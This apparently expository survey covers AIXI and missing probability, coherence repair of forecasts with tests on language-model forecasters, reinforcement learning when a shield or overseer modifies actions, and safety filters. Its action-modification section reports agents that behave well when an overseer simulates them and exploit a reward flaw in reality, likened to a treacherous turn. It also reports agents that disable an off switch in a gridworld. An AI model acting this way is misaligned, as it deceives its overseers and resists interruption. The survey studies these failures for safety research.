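These readings can recommend different actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action A gives a reward of 1, but the model loses 0.4 of its probability after A. Action B gives a certain reward of 0.8. The table shows the value of each action, first with these rewards and then after subtracting 1 from every reward.

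| Treatment of the missing 0.4 | A | B | Choice | A, shifted | B, shifted | Choice, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model (death, worth 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | 0 | −0.2 | A |
| Worst case (ignorance) | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | −0.4 | −0.2 | B |
| Normalized (defect) | 1 | 0.8 | A | 0 | −0.2 | A |

Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged, and Leike and Hutter note that such a shift never changes the best policy when the model's probabilities sum to one. This doesn't hold for the raw model, because the missing 0.4 of probability, which is treated as death, keeps its value of 0 while the value of everything else falls. Death therefore goes from being the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always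 negative. They suggest that designers could use this to build an agent that would end its own operation once it became capable enough, but concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

Normalization removes the dependence on the reward scale, but if the 0.4 was a real chance of destruction, the normalized agent ignores it and takes the risky action. The worst-case rule still produces cautious choices, and shifting the rewards doesn't change them, though Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

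The death and ignorance readings gave the same result for the original rewards only because the worst possible reward was 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the lost probability means death. If it means ignorance, the worst possible outcome afterwards is a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest reward in this environment, so action 2 is worth 4/3. If the probabilities are normalized, action 2 is worth 2. The cautious agent and the normalized agent therefore both take action 2, which an agent afraid of death would refuse.

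Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an unlimited future ignores endings more severely, counting only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, such as 0.01, followed by zeros forever. The original definition assigns the first action a value of zero because no infinite history follows it, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter recommend a definition that counts every reward the agent receives.

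An agent that starts with the raw model may end up with the normalized one anyway. Suppose it gives equal credence to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of dying from action A, which is 0.4 under the first and zero under the second. Each time the agent takes A and survives, the odds on the risky hypothesis are multiplied by 0.6. After ten survivals they are about 1 to 165. Only the agent's death could raise them, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying falls to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk, though it may still believe that a cliff it has never jumped off is deadly. A surviving agent therefore can't learn from experience that normalizing away a real danger was a mistake.

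### What normalization gains

Normalization does improve pure prediction in one important case, when some parts of a sequence follow a rule and others don't. For example, every even-numbered bit might copy the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Solomonoff's convergence result doesn't apply here, because the sequence as a whole may not come from any computable distribution. The same situation arises in classification, where a system sees an image, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. A simple rule may connect images to labels even if nothing simple determines which images arrive.

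Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalized predictor learns every pattern of this kind. Suppose a computable rule predicts some bits of a sequence and makes no prediction for the others. If its predictions are always right and continue indefinitely, the normalized probability of the correct bit tends to 1 at the points where the rule makes a prediction. The proof cuts each program off at its first disagreement with the rule, which is possible because the rule is computable. The programs that disagree with the rule then behave like programs that print one finite string and halt, and in the long run these have negligible weight compared with all the programs that fit the data.

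The raw predictor can fail even on the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues built a sequence that obeys the rule, but the missing probability repeatedly returns to a substantial level, so the probability of the correct bit does not converge to 1. This surprised them because the field's other results on prediction hold with or without normalization.

Normalization divides the probabilities of both bits by the same number, so it never changes which bit is more likely. The raw predictor also ends up ranking the correct bit first, but gives it too low a probability. Normalization therefore helps someone who has to weigh the probability against a stake, but not someone who only wants the likelier bit.

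Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the learning happens and whether it extends to patterns that are partly random. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes progress on both questions by changing the repair. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what randomized programs will output, including programs that use the oracle themselves. It answers at random in borderline cases where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. If a program outputs a one with probability 0.5, a zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle "completes" it by setting the probability of a one somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, whereas normalization would always give 0.71.

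After completion, the probabilities in every hypothesis sum to one, as do those of the best predictor for the whole collection. New hypotheses can also use this predictor. Kusum uses this to build a hypothesis that follows the partial pattern where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The two score the same on the copied steps, so any advantage must come from the pattern. If a program of *K* bits can specify the hypothesis, the hypothesis's total advantage over the predictor, measured in logarithmic loss, never exceeds *K* bits plus a constant, however long the sequence. The result covers patterns that fix only a range for each probability. However, no ordinary computer can act as a reflective oracle, and different oracles may distribute the missing probability differently.

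### Forecasts that contradict each other

A forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.5 has the opposite problem, because the probabilities add up to 1.2. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what is wrong with this. Suppose the forecaster will trade at prices equal to the stated probabilities. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for 0.7 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.5 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.2 and pays out 1 whether or not it rains, for a certain profit of 0.2. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they violate the probability axioms.

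The betting argument shows that the forecast is faulty but doesn't identify a replacement. To find one, suppose someone later scores the forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

| Forecast for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
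| Original: 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| Nearest coherent pair: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| Rescaled: 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.347 | 0.681 |

The nearest pair gets a lower penalty than the original whether or not it rains. Simple rescaling, which divides both numbers by 1.2, lowers the penalty more if the day stays dry but raises it if it rains.

Drawing each forecast as a point in a square explains the difference. The coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. Moving the forecast perpendicularly onto the diagonal brings it closer to every point on the diagonal, including both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty falls by the squared length of that move, which is 0.02 here. Rescaling instead moves the forecast toward (0, 0), so it reaches the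 diagonal farther from the rain end than the perpendicular move does.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Each continuous proper rule has a matching measure of distance. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that projecting an incoherent forecast onto the set of coherent ones under that measure lowers the total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no alternative to a coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every outcome. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the theorem, under further conditions, to forecasters with opinions about infinitely many events.

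The theorem also covers rules other than the one that probabilities must sum to one. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.95 and a broader event that includes it 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast under the Brier score's distance assigns 0.75 to both events. This change lowers the Brier penalty by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one does.

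The guarantee holds only if the distance matches the score. The rescaled pair in the rain example is the nearest valid pair under the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the two numbers are treated as a single distribution. That divergence doesn't match the Brier score or the usual logarithmic penalty for separate yes-or-no forecasts. The projection that matches the logarithmic penalty gives about 0.604 and 0.396.

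The guarantee also applies only to the total penalty. If it rains, lowering the rain forecast from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the penalty on that question from 0.09 to 0.16. The total still falls because the penalty on "no rain" drops from 0.25 to 0.16. But someone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast from the repair whenever it rains.

### Tests on language-model forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether such a repair helps in practice. They wrote ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one and whether rewordings of a question get the same probability. They applied these to eight models, using questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. They asked each model the related questions separately. A model failed a check if its answers were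 at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting websites.

More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but this depended heavily on the check. For the website questions, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on a check involving conditional probabilities and only 0.14 on one involving "or". For the news questions, the correlation was −0.36 on the negation check, so models that were more inconsistent on it tended to be somewhat more accurate.

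Their repair, ArbitrageForecaster, worked as follows:

1. Take the user's question and generate logically related ones, such as its negation.
2. Ask the model for a probability on each.
3. Find the consistent probabilities with which a bettor could guarantee the largest profit against the model's answers.
4. Return the new probability for the user's question.

For a single event and its negation, step 3 is the projection that matches the logarithmic penalty, so probabilities of 0.7 for the event and 0.5 for its negation become 0.604 and 0.396. Paleka and colleagues ran the repair on GPT-4o mini, sometimes feeding the repaired output back through the repair up to four times. The model became more consistent on the checks used in the repair, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

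This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the total penalty over all the related questions, while ArbitrageForecaster returns the answer to only one. Moving that answer toward what the other answers imply works like averaging two estimates. Averaging helps if their errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands a topic will probably make the same mistake in both. The repaired answers can also still be inconsistent. If a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6 and a rewording of that rewording 0.7, the repair returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first rewording.

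Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested newer models than Paleka and colleagues did, and measured incoherence across a whole set of answers instead of one rule at a time. They computed the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee from the answers. This profit equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single probability. In the rain example it is 0.1.

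The study used 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each day. A model received a stock's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 questions, and the model answered each in a separate session. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.033 too low, so a bettor who spreads one unit evenly over the three bets gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. With variations on this design, the study collected 365,100 answers.

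The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of the 15 models by guaranteed profit and by accuracy nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of these models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

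Incoherence also depended on how the researchers asked. For GPT-OSS-120B:

- Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced it almost to zero.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.
- Supplying a count of past returns in each range reduced it, but telling the model to make that count itself raised it considerably.
- Adding a recent headline about the company also raised it.
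- Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", usually raised it, in some cases about tenfold.

The single prompt is an alternative to repair, because the model's answers are nearly coherent when the prompt shows how the questions relate. This approach is practical only when someone knows the related questions in advance.

A more capable model can easily be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other, so the correlation of 0.91 does not show that making a model coherent would make it accurate. ArbitrageForecaster is the more direct test, and it made a model more consistent without a reliable gain in accuracy, though it is an older and smaller experiment on one model and a few checks. Coherence rules out some bad forecasts, but a forecast can satisfy every axiom and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster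 who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Projection loses information because different forecasts can produce the same result. It returns 0.6 and 0.4 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.5, but also for 0.9 and 0.7, for 0.5 and 0.3, and for a forecast that was already 0.6 and 0.4. Solomonoff normalization loses information in the same way. It turns raw predictions of 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, and leaves raw predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 unchanged. A user who sees only the result can't tell whether the model had nearly run out of hypotheses or had lost none.

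If an operator projected every model's answers in the stock experiment onto the coherent set, the guaranteed profit would fall to zero for all 15 models, and the 20% model would look as sound as the 0.2% model. The repaired forecasts might be slightly better, but the operator would lose a measure that ranked the models in nearly the same order as their accuracy did, and so would have less reason to distrust the weaker ones.

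The loss is greatest for questions about the distant future, where nobody can check accuracy for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit on its forecasts was between 0.7% and 0.8%, more than three times that for the next day. An overseer could see that difference before any of the outcomes were known.

The software has both the original and the projected probabilities when it carries out the repair, so storing the distance between them as a warning takes very little extra work. An operator could then use the repaired forecast when the distance is small and send the question to a person when it is large. This rule would still miss a model whose probabilities are wrong but consistent with one another.

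Training a model to be coherent makes the problem harder, because there is no original answer to compare with. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that the guaranteed profit might be used as a training signal, since it can be calculated exactly without knowing outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of their ten checks, including the negation check. If developers reward consistency directly, they can no longer assume that a consistent model is accurate, and will need to test its accuracy on resolved questions.

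## Mathematical results on learning when actions are corrected

When a shield corrects an agent's actions during training, the agent proposes one action and receives the reward for another. It may learn to work within the correction, to get around it, or to act as if it did not exist. Which of these it learns depends on details of the learning algorithm that make no difference when the environment carries out every action the agent proposes.

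### Separating proposed from executed actions

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that whatever the policy chooses is what happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

*P*(*a* | π, *s*),

which gives the probability that the environment receives action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary process this equals π(*a*|*s*). Under a shield that masks and renormalizes, it equals the shielded policy introduced earlier, π(*a*|*s*) · S(*s*, *a*) / Z.

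Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in one situation before letting it act in another. It also covers unwanted modifications, such as a damaged motor or errors from compressing a policy to fit limited hardware.

### Why equivalent objectives come apart

Many learning algorithms estimate a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on. In an ordinary decision process, three objectives lead to the same best policies:

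- Reward maximization judges a whole policy by the total reward it earns. Evolution strategies work this way, trying many variations of a policy and moving toward those that score best.
- Bellman optimality sets *Q*(*s*, *a*) equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm called Q-learning looks for numbers that satisfy this equation.
- The policy value objective uses the same equation with the policy's own next action in place of the best one. The algorithm called Sarsa does this, while steadily shifting the policy toward the actions with the highest values.

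With corrections, these objectives no longer agree. Reward maximization still finds the policy with the highest total reward, because that total includes the effects of the shield. The Bellman optimality equation contains rewards, state changes and a maximum over actions, but not the correction function *P*, so its solution is the policy that would be best without corrections. If a shield replaces swerving with braking, Q-learning assigns the result to braking and leaves its estimate for swerving unchanged.

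How Sarsa responds to corrections depends on whether "the policy's own next action" means the proposed action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses proposed actions Virtual Sarsa, and prove that it has the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses executed actions, so it assigns a lower value to entering states where correction is likely. But it still chooses its current action as if the environment will carry it out. An agent trained this way may therefore avoid states where a shield would correct it, yet propose a forbidden action whenever it reaches one.

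An agent can reduce the corrections it receives by steering toward states with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the overseer has no reason to step in. Reward maximization gives an agent an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive only to steer, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give it neither incentive.

The proofs have conditions that a real shield may violate. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are guaranteed to converge to their solutions only if the environment carries out every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action prevents this, and the estimate for that action then stays at its initial value. Empirical Sarsa may have no solution to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an overseer replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the policy proposes action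 3 with probability 1. When the probability is lower, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the policy should shift toward action 3. When the probability reaches 1, action 3 is worth −0.8, and the policy should shift away from it.

### The Simulation-Oversight test

To see what the algorithms learn in practice, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an overseer uses a simulation to decide whether to trust an agent. It has three states:

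- In Choice, the agent asks for either a simulated task or the real one. It gets the other one 10% of the time.
- In Sim, completing the task as intended earns 0, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1.
- In Real, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3.

The agent can also abort in any state, which earns −3. When the agent reaches Real, the overseer simulates what the agent's policy would do in Sim. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the overseer replaces the agent's real action with an abort.

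Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted ten million steps each. The average returns in the table follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| | Task requested | In Sim | In Real | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit (overseer aborts) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit (overseer aborts) | 0.6 |
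| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behavior | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent explored by picking a random action 10% of the time, so the simulated action was occasionally not exploiting, and the overseer let the real action through. When that happened, exploiting earned 3. Otherwise, the overseer aborted the task, and the algorithm recorded the −3 as the result of aborting. The agent's estimated value for exploiting therefore stayed at 3, and its estimate for the real task was 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The agent started out with the intended behavior because of the order in which the software broke ties, but training made its results much worse.

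Empirical Sarsa took the likely abort into account when choosing a task. It valued the real task at 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 and the simulated one at 0.6, so it stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data, but it found the policy with the highest return, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

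Langlois and Everitt nevertheless describe the two lowest-scoring algorithms as "arguably the most preferable". An agent that keeps trying to exploit the flaw and triggering aborts makes it obvious to the overseer that the reward function is wrong. The evolved policy passes every check, so it gives the overseer no such sign. They compare this policy to the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates until the stakes are high enough for it to stop cooperating.

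This argument depends on someone looking at the aborts and correcting the reward. If the overseer's software blocks the attempts and nobody reads the log, the Q-learning agent is just a bad agent that would exploit the flaw as soon as a check failed. The argument is strongest during development, when a visible failure does little harm and developers can still change the reward.

### The off switch and the whisky

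In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a special case of this problem, asking how to build agents that people can interrupt during training without affecting what the agents learn. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarizes their definition, a safely interruptible agent learns a policy that would earn the most reward if no interruption ever happened again. Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, turned the idea into a task in which an agent should "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

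In that task, the agent walks across a grid to a goal and passes through a square where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for good. It can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the off switch. A companion task puts a bottle of whisky on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both tasks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. Each algorithm behaved as desired in only one task. The algorithms treat interruption and drunkenness alike, as differences between the proposed and the executed action, so an agent that ignores corrections from its supervisor will also ignore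 damage to itself.

The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa comes from whether the algorithm's equation uses the proposed or the executed next action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed it to Sarsa being "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy it is following. That explanation can't be right, because Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy yet behaves like Q-learning. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, fits none of the categories. In a test where the environment favored whichever actions the policy made unlikely, it scored −0.54 on average, slightly worse than Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa (−0.46) and far worse than the evolution strategy (0.55).

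A developer can get the right behavior on both tasks by recording executed actions for the off switch and proposed actions for the whisky. Q-learning ignores the modification if the records pair each result with the executed action. If they pair it with the proposed action, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and takes it into account. This works only when the modification depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it doesn't work for an overseer who, as in the simulation test, reacts to what the policy would do in a different state.

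### Action aliasing

Recording proposals lets an agent learn about its shield, but it also means that the agent can't distinguish some proposals by experience. If the largest permitted action is 1, projection turns proposals of 1.5 and 5 into 1, so both lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. With more dimensions, it affects proposals that lie in the same direction out from the valid set. For the drone with a maximum thrust of 1, (3, 4) and (0.9, 1.2) both become (0.6, 0.8).

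Aliasing does no harm if 1 is the best permitted action, because proposals of 1.5 and 5 both produce it. But suppose the reward is −(*x* − 0.5)², where *x* is the executed action, so that the best action is 0.5. Both proposals then earn −0.25. An agent that proposes 5 and then tries 4.9 or 5.1 sees no change in its reward, so it has no indication that lowering its proposal far enough would increase the reward.

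The projection's effect on learning depends on where the developer puts it. These algorithms train two neural networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and here it outputs a single proposal *u*. The critic estimates the value *q* of an action. Training adjusts the actor's parameters θ in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

If the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals, and the actor's update is proportional to

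d*u*/dθ × d*q*/d*u*.

An accurate critic gives every proposal above 1 the same value, so d*q*/d*u* is zero there and the actor stops moving.

If the projection is part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the actor, and the critic learns only about executed actions. The update then has a third factor:

d*u*/dθ × d*x*/d*u* × d*q*/d*x*.

At *x* = 1, the last factor is −1, which correctly indicates that a smaller action would be better. But changing a proposal of 5 slightly leaves the executed action at 1, so d*x*/d*u* is zero and the whole product is zero, which is the zero-gradient problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) had derived the general form, in which the part of the gradient that points straight out of the valid set disappears and the part that runs along the boundary remains. At a corner, where several limits apply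 at once, the whole gradient may disappear.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is part of the policy or the environment, but they expected learning to suffer more when it is in the policy. A critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, so it is rarely perfectly flat outside the permitted range, and its remaining slope often moves the actor back toward that range. The derivative of the projection, by contrast, is calculated exactly and is always zero in the outward direction. For algorithms that sample actions at random and estimate only the value of states, such as A2C, the two designs produce identical updates because neither the states nor the rewards depend on where the projection happens.

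### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy is to make the aliased proposals different again by charging the agent for each correction. With the projection in the environment, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

*w* × (*u* − *x*)²,

where *w* sets its weight. A proposal of 5 then loses 16*w* and one of 1.5 loses 0.25*w*, so the critic slopes toward the permitted range. This changes the objective, since the agent now maximizes the task reward minus the penalties.

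A penalty in the reward doesn't fix the problem when the projection is in the policy, because the update still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Developers instead add the squared distance directly to the quantity that the actor minimizes. This term pulls a proposal of 5 down toward 1, but the pull shrinks to zero at the boundary, so it can't move the proposal on to 0.5. This term also ignores corrections that the action will cause later. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that predicts total future penalties from the proposal itself. Its gradient doesn't pass through the projection, and in their illustrations it moved the actor past the boundary to the best action inside.

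They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor (a drone with several rotors), steering a robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose actor outputs a single action. Higher (less negative) returns are better. For each method with a penalty, the table shows the best result from four penalty weights, which favors those methods somewhat.

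| | Projection in environment | With reward penalty | Projection in policy | With direct penalty | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the projection in the environment was clearly better than putting it in the policy on three tasks and about equal on the pendulum, as the theory predicted. With either remedy, the policy version improved on every task and often beat the environment version, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train because the software has to differentiate through the projection at every update.

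The penalty's weight matters a great deal. With the projection in the environment, a weight of 2 lowered the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, a weight of 1 reduced corrections from about 17 per episode to zero, but the agent had learned to avoid them by doing the task less well, and its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For A2C on the obstacle course, the larger weights lowered the return and increased corrections from 57 per episode to 100.

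Markgraf and colleagues saw no failures to converge with the projection in the environment, but Kushwaha and Biron (2026) later did. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents behind a filter to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four of ten training runs never learned, and their final returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible proposals to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the range of proposals, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned. The leftover slope that usually lets the actor recover was missing, probably because the filter mapped so many proposals to one action so early in training.

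A penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four runs and didn't affect the healthy ones. Kushwaha and Biron also tried the penalty with a critic trained on executed actions, a common alternative, and one run in ten still stalled. Whenever the filter acts, this critic has to rate a kind of proposal that wasn't in its training data.

### When a filter need not reduce performance

A filter can also reduce performance because, as Gros and colleagues point out, the safe action closest to the one the agent prefers isn't always the best safe action. Suppose a delivery van would have to drive at 80 km/h to catch a ferry, but any speed above 50 is unsafe. Projection lowers the speed to 50, but the van would still miss the ferry, so it would do better to drive at 30 and save fuel. Gros and colleagues recommend that a Q-learning agent choose the safe action with the highest estimated value, instead of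 choosing from all actions and then projecting.

Training the agent behind the filter can solve the same problem. If proposing 80 always leads to the van driving at 50 and missing the ferry, the agent can learn to propose 30. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this removes the loss entirely, because the best return an agent can achieve behind a perfect filter equals the best return of any policy that never causes a failure.

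The proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure forever. A safe action is one that is certain to keep the agent in this set. A perfect filter *f* replaces every unsafe proposal with some safe action and leaves every safe proposal alone. The best value that an agent can achieve behind the filter satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all proposals *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *f*(*s*, *a*)) + γ × expected *V*(next state) ].

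The corrected action *f*(*s*, *a*) is always safe, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal too.

The filter may even choose its replacements badly, as projection does with the van, because the agent can learn to propose something better. The theorem does need these assumptions:

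- Every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever.
- The environment's behavior and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The filter is perfect, and it never changes.
- The same filter runs at deployment.

The last assumption matters because of aliasing. If 1 is the best permitted action and the filter changes 5 to 1, a policy that proposes 5 is optimal while the filter is in place, and training does not discourage it. If an operator then removes the filter, the policy's action will be 5.

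A filter that is too strict also breaks the guarantee, because it may block the best safe action. The guarantee compares the filtered agent only with other safe policies, so a safety limit can still greatly reduce reward. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a simulated running robot with no constraint earned a reward of 10,194 but broke its speed limit on 98% of steps, while the filtered agent earned 2,710. Two methods that taught the agent to obey the limit without a filter earned about the same as the filtered agent, so the loss came mostly from the limit itself. The theorem also takes the reward function as given, so if the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit with safe actions, the best policy behind the filter will exploit it.

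This theorem is consistent with the stalled training runs. It establishes that an optimal policy exists with the filter in place, and that an algorithm with a convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee if its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. Markgraf and colleagues note that agents with continuous actions rarely find optimal policies in practice. In the example with a best action of 0.5, the filter leaves that action available, but an agent stuck at 5 may never discover it. Oh and colleagues leave open how fast agents learn with a filter.

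Their experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop, and it allowed no violations in any of five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Agents trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. This supports the theorem's practical implication, although neither filter was guaranteed to be perfect. For instance, the look-ahead filter rejects a safe action when its backup controller can't stop the car in time, even if a better controller could.

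Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They state that the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of the robot they built, because their filter is a neural network that only approximates a perfect one. In a simulated walking task, the robot still kept clear of protected areas 99.95% of the time and retained 97% of the return it earned without a filter.

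They also deal with a case that the theorem excludes. After a hard enough push, every action available to the robot may cause harm. The valid set is then empty, so projection is undefined. Their filter instead moves toward the action with the least predicted harm. When someone pushes the robot hard near a person, the robot stops trying to balance and falls away from that person.

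## Experiments on enforced formats and accuracy

In 2024 Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models solved school mathematics problems and letter puzzles less accurately when they had to reason inside a JSON object than in ordinary prose. Later papers often cite this as evidence that constrained decoding damages reasoning. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the structured and unstructured runs used different prompts.

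A developer who switches a program to JSON usually changes both the prompt, which now asks for JSON, and the decoder, which now masks tokens that would make the JSON invalid. If accuracy falls, either change could be responsible. Sampling methods that correct the bias of masking can recover only the accuracy lost to masking.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Each model answered under three conditions:

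- a prompt that mentioned no format, so the model answered freely
- a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with no mask
- the same prompt with a mask that enforced the format

The difference between the first two conditions is the accuracy lost by requesting a format, and the difference between the last two is the accuracy lost by enforcing it. All four formats left room for reasoning before the answer. The researchers gave credit for a correct answer even if it broke the format, so a missing brace couldn't lower the score by itself.

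Among the open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the request alone. The table averages over the three tasks, the formats and several versions of the prompt.

| | Accuracy of free answers | Change with request only | Change with request and enforcement |
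|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
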